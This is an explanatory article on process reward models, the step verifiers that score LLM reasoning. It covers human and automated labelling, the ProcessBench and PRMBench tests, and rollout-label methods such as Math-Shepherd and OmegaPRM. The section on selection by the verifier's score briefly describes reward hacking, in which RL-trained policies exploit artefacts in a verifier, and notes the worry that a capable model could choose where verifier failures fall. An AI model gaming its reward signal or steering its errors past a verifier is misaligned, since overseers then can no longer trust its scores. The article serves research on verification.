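# Automated step verifiers for language-model reasoning and how well they generalise

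## What a step verifier does and why machines label its training data

Large language models tackle mathematics, programming and science questions by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. A step verifier is a second model that reads this reasoning and scores each step, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. Researchers mostly call it a process reward model (PRM). An outcome verifier, or outcome reward model (ORM), gives a single score to a complete solution. Developers use both to pick the best of many attempts and to supply rewards in training, and a step verifier can also guide a search while a solution is being written. Training a step verifier requires many steps already marked right or wrong. People marked them at first, but machines now do most of the marking, and how well the resulting verifiers work on problems unlike those they were trained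 on is still an open question.

### One problem, two verifiers

A bag holds 64 marbles, of which 9 are red and 7 are blue. What fraction of the marbles is red or blue, in lowest terms? Suppose a model answers like this:

1. Red and blue marbles together number 9 + 7 = 16.
2. So the fraction is 16/64.
3. The digit 6 appears above and below the line, so cancel it: 16/64 = 1/4.
4. The answer is 1/4.

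The answer is right, but the third step is invalid. Cancelling a digit is not division. It happens to work for 16/64, but it would wrongly turn 13/36 into 1/6.

An outcome verifier takes in the whole solution and returns one number. Its training labels normally come from comparing final answers with an answer key, and this solution matches the key, so it would count as a good example. A step verifier returns four numbers. With invented but plausible scores:

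| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | – | – | – | – | 0.95 |
| Step verifier | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The 0.02 is the product of the four step scores, read as the chance that every step is correct. Taking the lowest score instead would give 0.05.

A reasoning trace is the full sequence of steps, and a step is the text between two separators. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses line breaks as separators. The base policy is the model whose reasoning one wants to improve. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next step.

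The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a perfect verifier raises that to 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1 and N = 20 that is 88%, so even a policy that usually fails can do well if the verifier can identify the two or so correct solutions. Beam search applies the scores earlier. It holds B partial solutions, samples C possible next steps for each, and keeps the B best of the B × C results. With a good step verifier, beam search would drop the marble solution at step three, before the model had written step four.

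Reinforcement learning changes the base policy itself, making it more likely to write what earned a high reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an outcome version in which the policy writes a group of solutions to one problem and each solution gets one reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token (word fragment) of that solution. If the rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half the group is right, every token of the marble solution gets +1, including those in the digit-cancelling. A step verifier instead supplies a separate reward at the end of each step, so the third step can lose credit while the first two keep theirs.

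### Two experiments with human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, reports the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators read a model's solution alongside a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it was labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or had flagged a problem as ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

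The two verifiers had nearly the same error rate on final answers. When choosing among 96 samples from the same fine-tuned policy, the step verifier got 14.1% of problems wrong and the outcome verifier 14.8%. Trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with at least one bad step in the solution, was 3.5% for the step verifier and 4.4% for the outcome verifier. This gap means little because the figures change by several points depending on whether one rater or both had to object.

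Part of the reason may be that the outcome verifier had learned to check steps, even though it was trained only on answer-key labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer-key labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and cautioned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. It does sometimes happen, though. When asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, one of their models, trained on final answers alone, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct 12. That model's trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions, although their final-answer error rates were similar (23.5% and 22.3%).

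Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH dataset) and far more labels. Their training data, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative, using neutral for steps that were sound but made no progress. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. For most of the project, they stopped labelling each solution at its first wrong step.

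In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, the researchers selected solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current verifier rated highly, since the verifier had to be mistaken about something in them. In smaller-scale tests, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient. It also means that labellers would almost never see a lucky solution like the marble one, because its answer is right.

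The step verifier selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems when choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and the step verifier's lead grew with the number of samples. Because the two verifiers had trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on small models. They used the large step verifier in place of human labellers to give the same solutions three kinds of label. Training on step labels gave the best results at every data size. They attributed the earlier near-tie between step and outcome supervision to scale, since their curves show similar performance from a little step supervision and a lot of outcome supervision.

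### Why the labelling moved to machines

The public *PRM800K* repository shows one record in full. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the model's solution has sixteen steps. The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵. The labeller rated the first two steps neutral and the third negative, rated four alternatives to the third step, and then stopped. This took 278 seconds. One record is weak evidence, but if it were typical, labelling the 101,599 solutions in the unfiltered dataset would have taken about 8,000 hours.

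A large company can pay for that once, but the expense recurs because PRM800K covers solutions by a single model, and the next model writes different ones. The work also grows with the length of the reasoning, since each step needs a label, whereas an outcome verifier needs one label for the whole solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that solutions in two test sets for step verifiers average 7.1 and 13.4 steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that once tasks approach expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors at all.

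*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes two main ways to label steps automatically. The first is to infer a step's quality from outcomes, for instance by sampling continuations from that step and counting how many reach the known answer (a rollout label). The second is to have a language model judge the step directly.

Early results were disappointing. Setlur and colleagues, citing *DeepSeekMath*, put the gain of automated step verifiers over outcome verifiers at 1 to 2%, especially as rewards in reinforcement learning, and wrote of "serious doubts over their utility". The human-labelled verifier had beaten the outcome verifier by 9 points on a set of fresh exam questions. The settings differ too much for a fair comparison, but a drop of that size raises the question of what the machine labels were missing. Setlur's team argued that the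 labels measured the wrong thing and proposed rewarding the progress a step makes, as measured under a second model.

### Label error and generalisation error

A step verifier can be wrong because its training data contains flawed judgments (label error) or because the trained model generalises poorly (generalisation error). *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists both as obstacles to reward modelling. It discusses label error in human judgments, where a rater has incomplete information or lacks the time to check, but machine labels have flaws of their own.

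In the marble problem, if a model continues the solution from "16/64 = 1/4" a hundred times, nearly every continuation will end at 1/4, so a rollout label marks the digit-cancelling step as good. A verifier that reproduced such labels perfectly would still be wrong about step three, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce the mistake. Generalisation error is the error that remains when the labels are right. A verifier trained on flawless labels for fraction problems may still misjudge a step in a proof by induction, because nothing in its training resembled one.

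*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) compared verifiers on grade-school problems whose solution steps had been annotated by humans. A verifier trained on the machine-made Math-Shepherd labels was the best at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but it lagged at locating the wrong step. The paper attributes this weakness to noise in the step labels, which is plausible, though the difference in test scores doesn't prove it.

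A competent person can find label error by re-marking a sample of the training problems, while generalisation error appears only on new inputs. A poor score on new problems usually mixes the two, which makes them harder to separate in practice. Label error calls for better labels, and generalisation error calls for broader training data or a different kind of verifier.

### How a new input can differ from the training data

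Five kinds of change matter for step verifiers. The problem may be harder, the subject may be new, a different model may have written the solution, the trace may have an unfamiliar style, or the user may see the trace only because the verifier scored it highly.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing step verifiers typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the two datasets that supply most of their training data.

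Lightman and colleagues ran an early and fairly encouraging test of whether a step verifier works on new subjects. They used questions from recent American school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from the AMC mathematics competitions, all newer than the model's training data. Choosing among 100 sampled solutions per question, the step verifier got 72.9% right overall, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome verifier did worse than voting in all three school subjects, so using a verifier can lower accuracy when the material changes. The step verifier beat voting on every exam, but the question sets are small (its lead in calculus is three questions out of 45), and Lightman and colleagues claim only that it tolerates "a modest amount" of shift. School chemistry is also close to mathematics in form. Zheng and colleagues observe that a step in a derivation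 and a step in a program's execution are different kinds of object, so a verifier for one may need rebuilding for the other.

A change of solver is harder to notice, because the problems stay the same. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish it from a change in the questions and attribute it to differences in how models of different types and sizes reason. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), verifiers trained on a weak model's solutions were used to choose among solutions by stronger models. They still helped, but the gain was smaller with one of the stronger solvers. The paper suggests that the verifier may have learned only how the weak model behaves.

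Style often changes along with the solver. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) contrasts Llama models, which write fewer and more structured steps, with Qwen models, which write at greater length. Long traces may also contain mistakes that the model corrects a few lines later, which are rare in short traces. Labels that stop at the first error, as most of PRM800K's do, give a verifier almost no examples of such corrections.

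Selection by the verifier's own score differs from the other changes because the verifier's user causes it. A verifier that gives a top score to one wrong solution in a thousand would do very well on randomly drawn solutions. But if best-of-N samples 1,860 solutions to a problem the base policy almost never solves, about two of the wrong ones will get top scores, and it will probably return one of them. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it makes the base policy more likely to write whatever scored well. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this kind of reward hacking, in which policies exploit systematic artefacts in a step verifier without reasoning any better. A low average error rate offers little protection, because it doesn't show where the errors fall. UK AISI's alignment team notes in its research agenda that learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed,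 while the worst case for safety is a capable model that can choose where they occur.

### Where there is no answer key

If a problem has a known answer, a developer can check the model's answer against it and may not need a verifier. Uesato and colleagues made roughly this distinction, saying that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and step feedback suits the rest. Lightman and colleagues expected easily checked answers to disappear in more complex domains. UK AISI is worried about complex code and scientific analyses that take too long or are too difficult for people to evaluate accurately.

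But rollout labels and the usual best-of-N test both need an answer key, so much of the training and testing of step verifiers happens on problems where they are least needed. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a member of UK AISI's alignment team said the default approach is to train models where verifiers exist, use them where verifiers don't, and "sort of hope that it works out".

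Researchers can partly work around this. They can hold out a subject or difficulty level whose answers they know and treat those answers as unknown, or pay experts to mark a few thousand reasoning traces by hand. Both methods require someone who can recognise a right answer or a wrong step, so neither works for problems that experts cannot check.

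## How a step verifier's accuracy is measured

Researchers test step verifiers in two ways. In the indirect test, the verifier chooses among finished solutions, and researchers count how often its choice has the right final answer. In the direct test, they check whether the verifier finds the first wrong step in solutions that people have marked. Early work relied mainly on the indirect test, which needs only an answer key. The two tests often rank verifiers differently.

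### Choosing among finished solutions

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a typical indirect test. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to every problem in seven sets of mathematics and science questions. Each verifier scored the steps of these solutions and selected the solution with the highest product of step scores. Majority voting over the same eight solutions reached 66.2% accuracy on average. At least one of the eight was right on 74.7% of problems, which is the most any verifier could achieve. The seven open verifiers from other groups scored between 61.6% and 64.9%, all below majority voting, which needs no verifier.

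A best-of-N result also depends on how the step scores are combined into one. The Qwen team compared using the product, the lowest score and the last score. Verifiers trained on rollout labels did best with the last score, while those trained on labels from people or from a judge model did better with the product or the lowest score. The methods differ because the scores mean different things. If each score is the chance that one step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. A verifier trained on rollout labels instead estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and its last score already takes all the earlier steps into account. A best-of-N result therefore applies to a verifier used with a particular solver, value of N and method of combining scores.

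### ProcessBench

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step verifiers directly on 3,400 cases. (This group, from the Qwen team, is not the Zheng and colleagues who wrote the 2026 survey.) Each case contains a problem, a solution divided into steps, and a label giving the position of the first wrong step or recording that there is none. The verifier has to return the same label.

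In one case, the problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn 208° into −28°, which leads to the answer 28. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the correct answer is 152. The label marks the step with the false identity, and a verifier that flags only a later step gets no credit.

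The problems come from the test sets of four collections, with 400 cases from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some models split their work into many short paragraphs and others into a few long ones, so the researchers had a language model divide every solution again into steps of comparable size. They then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

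The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. They still hesitated over the harder problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and if necessary a fifth marked it too. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts named the same step, which excluded about 30% of the solutions.

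ProcessBench requires a verifier to identify only the first error, because whether later steps are correct can be debatable. Suppose a solver finds x = 2 when x should be 3, then does faultless algebra with the 2. Markers might disagree about whether that algebra is correct. Errors include mistakes in calculation or logic, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications.

Among solutions with the right answer, the ProcessBench annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. This matters for every method that learns from final answers. Some of the errors may be mild, since the ProcessBench rules also count it as an error when a solver spots a pattern and doesn't justify it. The solvers were open models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the rate rose with difficulty for all of them, so the trend isn't due to one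 bad solver.

### What the F1 score rewards

ProcessBench yields two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean. The Qwen team trained one verifier on its own rollout labels that got 13.2% on the flawed OlympiadBench solutions and 28.0% on the sound ones, so its score was

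F1 = (2 × 13.2 × 28.0) / (13.2 + 28.0) = 739.2 / 41.2 = 17.9.

The ordinary average would be 20.6. F1 is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower figure, so a verifier can't score well by always giving the same verdict. A verifier that accepts everything gets 0% on flawed reasoning and 100% on correct reasoning, for an average of 50 and an F1 of 0.

The two accuracies are more informative than the F1 score. An accuracy of 28.0% on sound solutions means that this verifier wrongly reported an error in 72% of them. Flawed OlympiadBench solutions average 8.9 steps, so picking a step at random from a solution known to be flawed would find the error about 11% of the time. The verifier's 13.2% on flawed solutions is hardly better. Another Qwen verifier, trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels, scored 7.4% on flawed solutions and 93.8% on sound ones for the same problems, giving an F1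 of 13.7. The two F1 scores are only about four points apart, even though the first verifier rejects most solutions and the second accepts nearly all of them, a difference that would be obvious to anyone using them for search.

The headline number is a plain average of the four F1 scores, so the 400 GSM8K cases count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH. A verifier that outputs a score between 0 and 1 also needs a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. For two verifiers from the developer Skywork, Zheng and colleagues picked the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K cases, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets it at 0.5 for its own verifier. Small differences between papers may come only from the choice of cut-off.

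### PRMBench

ProcessBench collects mistakes that models made unprompted, whereas *PRMBENCH* uses mistakes introduced on purpose. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, and had GPT-4o rewrite them so that each contained a particular kind of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels, and on average about two steps in a solution are faulty.

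The test cases fall into nine categories in three groups. "Simplicity" covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. "Soundness" covers steps that contradict known facts or other steps, apply a rule where it doesn't hold, or state a falsehood with great confidence. "Sensitivity" covers missing conditions and statements subtly altered to mislead, and also includes 165 samples of alternative correct solutions, which a verifier should accept. The overall score combines an F1 for correct steps with an F1 for faulty ones, and random guessing scores 50.

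PRMBench's clearest additions to ProcessBench are redundancy and circularity, because ProcessBench annotators look for errors and a redundant step can be true. PRMBench also scores steps after the first fault and shows which kinds of fault a verifier misses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of two verifiers that the Qwen team released, scores 78.6 on confident falsehoods, 60.3 on missing conditions and 50.4 on redundant steps, which is no better than guessing. The step labels also show when a verifier is too lenient. For example, ReasonEval-7B accepts 95.5% of the correct steps but catches only 21.2% of the faulty ones.

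Low scores for simplicity matter most when a verifier is meant to reward progress, as Setlur and colleagues propose, because it should then not pass a step that is true but useless. They matter less when the verifier is trained to judge whether a step is correct, since a useless step can still be correct.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked only a tenth of the samples and judged over 92% of the edits to be correct and reasonable. If the rest are similar, up to about 500 samples contain a doubtful edit.

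In an example that Song and colleagues print in full, steps are labelled wrong for being irrelevant, although the category is supposed to test factual soundness. The problem asks for a product of four factors, each of them 1 plus a cosine, and the edited solution uses the formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help. Steps 8 to 15 are labelled wrong. But the formula in step 9 is a true identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it properly. The first false statement comes in step 12, which takes the sine of π/4 to be 1. Step 14 includes the correct remark that this approach doesn't help. A verifier that accepts steps 9 to 11 as true loses marks for it. One example doesn't show how common such labels are.

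The two direct tests can rank the same verifiers differently. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained PathFinder-PRM-7B, a verifier that checks a step for mathematical errors and inconsistencies, then uses the results to score it. It scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the two released Qwen verifiers, on PRMBench (67.7 to 65.5) but lower on ProcessBench (69.5 to 73.5).

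### The case against relying on best-of-N

The Qwen team argued in 2025 that best-of-N alone is a misleading way to judge step verifiers. The team had a stake in this conclusion, since several members had built ProcessBench and the team's own verifiers do well on it. However, readers can check most of the argument against published figures.

If a solver often reaches right answers by wrong steps, best-of-N gives a verifier credit for choosing such a solution. A stricter verifier would mark down the digit-cancelling marble solution, but it would lose the point if it then chose a tidier solution with a wrong answer. The Qwen team checked a sample of solutions with correct answers by hand and found, as ProcessBench had, that flawed solutions become more common as problems get harder.

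A verifier that misses these flaws will therefore look better than it is. To see how many verifiers miss them, the team used the 521 ProcessBench cases with a right answer and a wrong step. The two released Qwen verifiers located the wrong step in 53.9% and 58.1% of cases, while the next best open verifier did so in 38.2%. These figures are again plain averages over the four collections, so GSM8K has the same weight as the others despite contributing only seven cases. Counting every case equally gives about 56% and 66% for the Qwen verifiers and 33% for the next best, so the Qwen verifiers still lead.

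The table compares the tests. The PRMBench figures come from Song and colleagues, except those for the verifier trained on PRM800K, which come from Pala and colleagues. All other figures come from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

| Verifier | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 | Wrong steps located behind right answers (%) | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
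| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2 | 31.5 | 13.9 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8 | 42.1 | 27.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 | 53.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (outcome verifier) | 68.9 | 38.9 | – | – |
| Majority voting | 66.2 | – | – | – |

The first three rows differ by less than a point on best-of-8 but by 25 points on ProcessBench. When the Qwen team compared sources of labels, the order reversed between the two tests. Song and colleagues ran their own best-of-8 comparison with a stronger solver, QwQ-32B-Preview, and found a rank correlation of −0.05 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between its results and PRMBench scores. However, the seven verifiers they compared had best-of-8 averages between 72.7% and 75.1%, so chance could easily have changed their order. Best-of-8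 may not be sensitive enough to separate verifiers of this quality. The experiment also shows how much the solver matters, because with QwQ-32B-Preview every verifier beat majority voting, which scored only 56.1%.

When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score largely determines the result. In four verifiers (two from the EurusPRM series, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), that lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so these verifiers were behaving much like outcome verifiers. The Qwen team blames developers for tuning their verifiers to best-of-N. But rollout labels could produce the same pattern without any tuning, because a solution's chance of success is zero once it has stated a wrong answer. A verifier that had learned these labels well would give its lowest score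 at that step.

One argument for best-of-N is that many users only want the right answer and don't mind if the model reached it by luck. The table supports this view. On best-of-8, the 72-billion-parameter outcome verifier comes within half a point of the step verifier of the same size, even though it scores 38.9 on ProcessBench and the step verifier scores 78.3. That 39-point gap would matter little to a developer who only wanted to use either verifier to pick answers.

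The reply works as long as the solution is finished and only its answer matters. It doesn't help someone who wants a proof, or who wants to reward each step during training. It also doesn't settle the matter for guided search, where the verifier has to judge unfinished solutions. The direct tests don't always predict which verifier will do better there. When Pala and colleagues let verifiers choose each next step for a 7-billion-parameter model, their verifier led to 48.3% correct answers and the smaller Qwen verifier to 46.8%, although the Qwen verifier scores higher on ProcessBench. A 1.5-point gap between two verifiers is weak evidence, but it suggests that a verifier should be tested on the task it will be used for.

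### Scores in 2026 and errors in the tests

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest high scores, 74.6 on PRMBench and 75.8 on ProcessBench, for a 14-billion-parameter verifier. The PRMBench score is well above 68.8, the best in the original PRMBench comparison. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is missing from the GPRM tables, had already reached 78.3, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model that Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, got 87.9 in 2024. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still finds a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM verifier strongest overall on ProcessBench.

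Step verifiers differ in how much of a solution they are given. A conventional one judges each step from the problem and the steps so far, while the GPRM verifier and a judge model given the whole solution also use the steps that follow. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which their verifier flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that the solver later recovered from. Using later steps is fair when marking finished solutions, but during a search those steps don't exist yet, and generating them takes extra computation.

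The easier parts of ProcessBench are nearly saturated. o1-mini scored 93.2 on the GSM8K cases and 88.9 on MATH, and *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes two of the four parts as effectively saturated by modern models. It adds that the harder problems have been public for years, so a verifier may remember the solution instead of checking the steps. *Hard2Verify* (2025) addresses this by using recent olympiad problems and solutions by frontier models.

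Verifiers have more room to improve on PRMBench, since the human volunteers scored 83.8. That score comes from only three people and 450 samples, so it is a rough reference point rather than an upper limit. The general models in the GPRM comparison on both tests date from 2024, and a current frontier model would probably do better. PRMBench has its own contamination problem because some of its solutions come from the training portion of PRM800K, which many step verifiers train on. Unless a developer removes the overlap, a verifier may have already seen the correct version of a solution when it is tested on finding the errors in the edited version.

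Nobody seems to have published an independent re-marking of either test. Zheng and colleagues warn that some ProcessBench labels may be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems. Their agreement figures support this warning. Among the solutions that the team kept, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K ones but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which sets the same task for logic and science questions, discarded only about 15% of its material, but its annotators could read one another's objections before deciding again.

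Discarding disputed cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it makes the test less like real use, where a verifier also has to judge solutions that experts disagree on. It also leaves small samples. Omni-MATH contributes only 241 sound solutions, so an accuracy of 80% on them has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, without accounting for any wrong labels.

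## Labelling steps by sampling continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a large public dataset of rollout labels, which count how often continuations sampled from a step reach the known answer. Many later projects copied the method. It is cheaper than paying people to label steps, but the labels depend on the ability of the model that writes the continuations.

### The Math-Shepherd procedure

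Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution into steps. For each step, a second model, the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step. It writes N independent continuations, each ending in an answer. If c of these answers match the answer key, the step gets one of two labels:

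soft label: y = c / N

hard label: y = 1 if c ≥ 1, and y = 0 if c = 0

With eight continuations and three successes, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

The step verifier learns from these labels by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If the label is y and the verifier's score is r, the loss for that step is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

Over many similar steps, this loss is lowest when r equals their average label. A verifier trained on soft labels therefore learns to predict the completer's success rate. With hard labels, it learns to predict the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds.

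To get solutions to label, the researchers trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems and sampled 15 solutions per problem from each. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They used LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, as the completer, with N = 8. They trained on hard labels, mainly because a language model can learn a yes-or-no label without changes to its architecture.

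When choosing among 256 DeepSeek-67B solutions per problem, the step verifier got 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of MATH500 (500 held-out MATH problems) right. An outcome verifier got 92.6% and 45.3%, and majority voting got 88.2% and 45.4%. In reinforcement learning, rewarding every step raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while rewarding only the outcome raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

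On MATH, the verifier also beat one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. The automatic labels were not necessarily more accurate. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times larger and that PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test.

They checked label accuracy directly on only 160 GSM8K steps, which they marked by hand. When LLaMA2-70B wrote four continuations per step, hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time. Two older methods, which compare each step with reference solutions, reached about 75%. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about five points either way. The steps also came only from grade-school problems, and LLaMA2-70B is ten times the size of the model that labelled the dataset.

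### Finding the first error with fewer continuations

Labelling every step takes a lot of computation. At eight continuations per step, 1,000 solutions of 10 steps each require 80,000 continuations. If the 440,000 Math-Shepherd solutions averaged only five steps, labelling them at the same rate would have taken about 17.6 million.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the sampling needed with a method called OmegaPRM. A verifier can learn from labels that stop at the first error, so OmegaPRM searches only for that error. The researchers assume that the completer will succeed at least once from any point before the first error and never from a point after it. The search starts at the middle of a flawed solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, the first error must be in the second half; otherwise,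 it must be in the first. Repeating this on the half containing the error soon leaves a single step.

In the paper's illustration, the completer succeeds 25% of the time after step 4, 50% after step 6 and never after step 7, so step 7 contains the first error. A 10-step solution needs at most four such tests. At eight continuations per test, 1,000 solutions need at most 32,000 completions instead of 80,000. The saving grows with length, since a 100-step solution needs seven tests instead of 100. However, if all eight continuations from a correct midpoint fail, the search moves to the wrong half and will label a correct step as the first error.

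OmegaPRM also reuses the continuations. Each one completes a new solution to the problem, so the algorithm stores it in a tree of partial solutions and may later search it for errors too. It favours parts of the tree that it has seldom visited, and continuations with a high value of

0.5^(1 − s) × 0.9^(length / 500),

where s is the completer's success rate at the point where the continuation starts and length is measured in tokens. A 500-token continuation scores 0.84 if s is 0.9 and 0.48 if s is 0.1. The aim is to find wrong answers in places where the completer usually succeeds, much as Lightman's team had sent its labellers convincing wrong solutions.

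With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 200,000 data points by testing every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, which they describe as a 75-fold gain in efficiency. Binary search explains only a small part of the gain, because they divided solutions into about 16 pieces and the search replaces 16 tests with four. The rest must come from reusing continuations or from how they counted data points. Many examples in a tree also share most of their text, so the 15 million contain less information than the same number of independent examples. They trained the final verifier on a random 1.5 million.

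Most of Gemini Pro's reported improvement on MATH500, from 51% to 69.4%, came from voting. The first figure is for a single attempt and the second is for a vote among 64 solutions, weighted by the verifier's scores. An ordinary majority vote reached 67.2%, so the verifier added 2.2 points. A verifier trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points, and one trained on the Math-Shepherd data added nothing. With Gemma 2 27B as the solver, an ordinary majority vote reached 54.7%, and the weighted vote reached 58.2% with OmegaPRM, 57.4% with Math-Shepherd and 57.2% with PRM800K. OmegaPRM scored highest with both solvers, but MATH500 has 500 problems, so a one-point lead amounts to five problems.

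Other fields have since adopted the tree search. Zheng and colleagues list versions for machine translation and for program code in their 2026 survey.

### How a rollout label goes wrong

Real completers sometimes fail from sound partial solutions and succeed from flawed ones. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, a hard label marks the step as correct with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

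If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step in a hard problem, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%, so the method will usually mislabel the step as wrong. If the completer recovers 30% of the time from a wrong step, perhaps because it corrects the mistake, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%, so the method will nearly always label the step correct.

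| Continuations per step | Correct step (p = 0.05) marked wrong | Wrong step (p = 0.30) marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 76% |
| 8 | 66% | 94% |
| 32 | 19% | over 99.9% |

With more continuations, fewer correct steps are labelled wrong, but more wrong steps are labelled correct. This fits what Wang and colleagues found on 160 hand-marked steps, where hard labels became less accurate once N, the number of continuations per step, went above four. They attributed the drop to wrong steps from which the completer still reached the right answer.

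A soft label doesn't have this problem, because more continuations only bring it closer to p. With eight continuations it is still a rough estimate. For p = 0.30 its standard error is 0.16, so labels of 0.125 and 0.5 would both be unsurprising. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) varies the number of continuations between 6 and 32 instead of fixing it. Setlur and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget between labelling more solutions and sampling more continuations from each point. Labelling more solutions helped most when the budget was small, and sampling more continuations helped most when it was large.

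But even unlimited sampling would give the wrong step in this example a label of 0.30 and the correct one 0.05. These labels would accurately estimate the completer's success rate from each step but still rank the steps in the wrong order.

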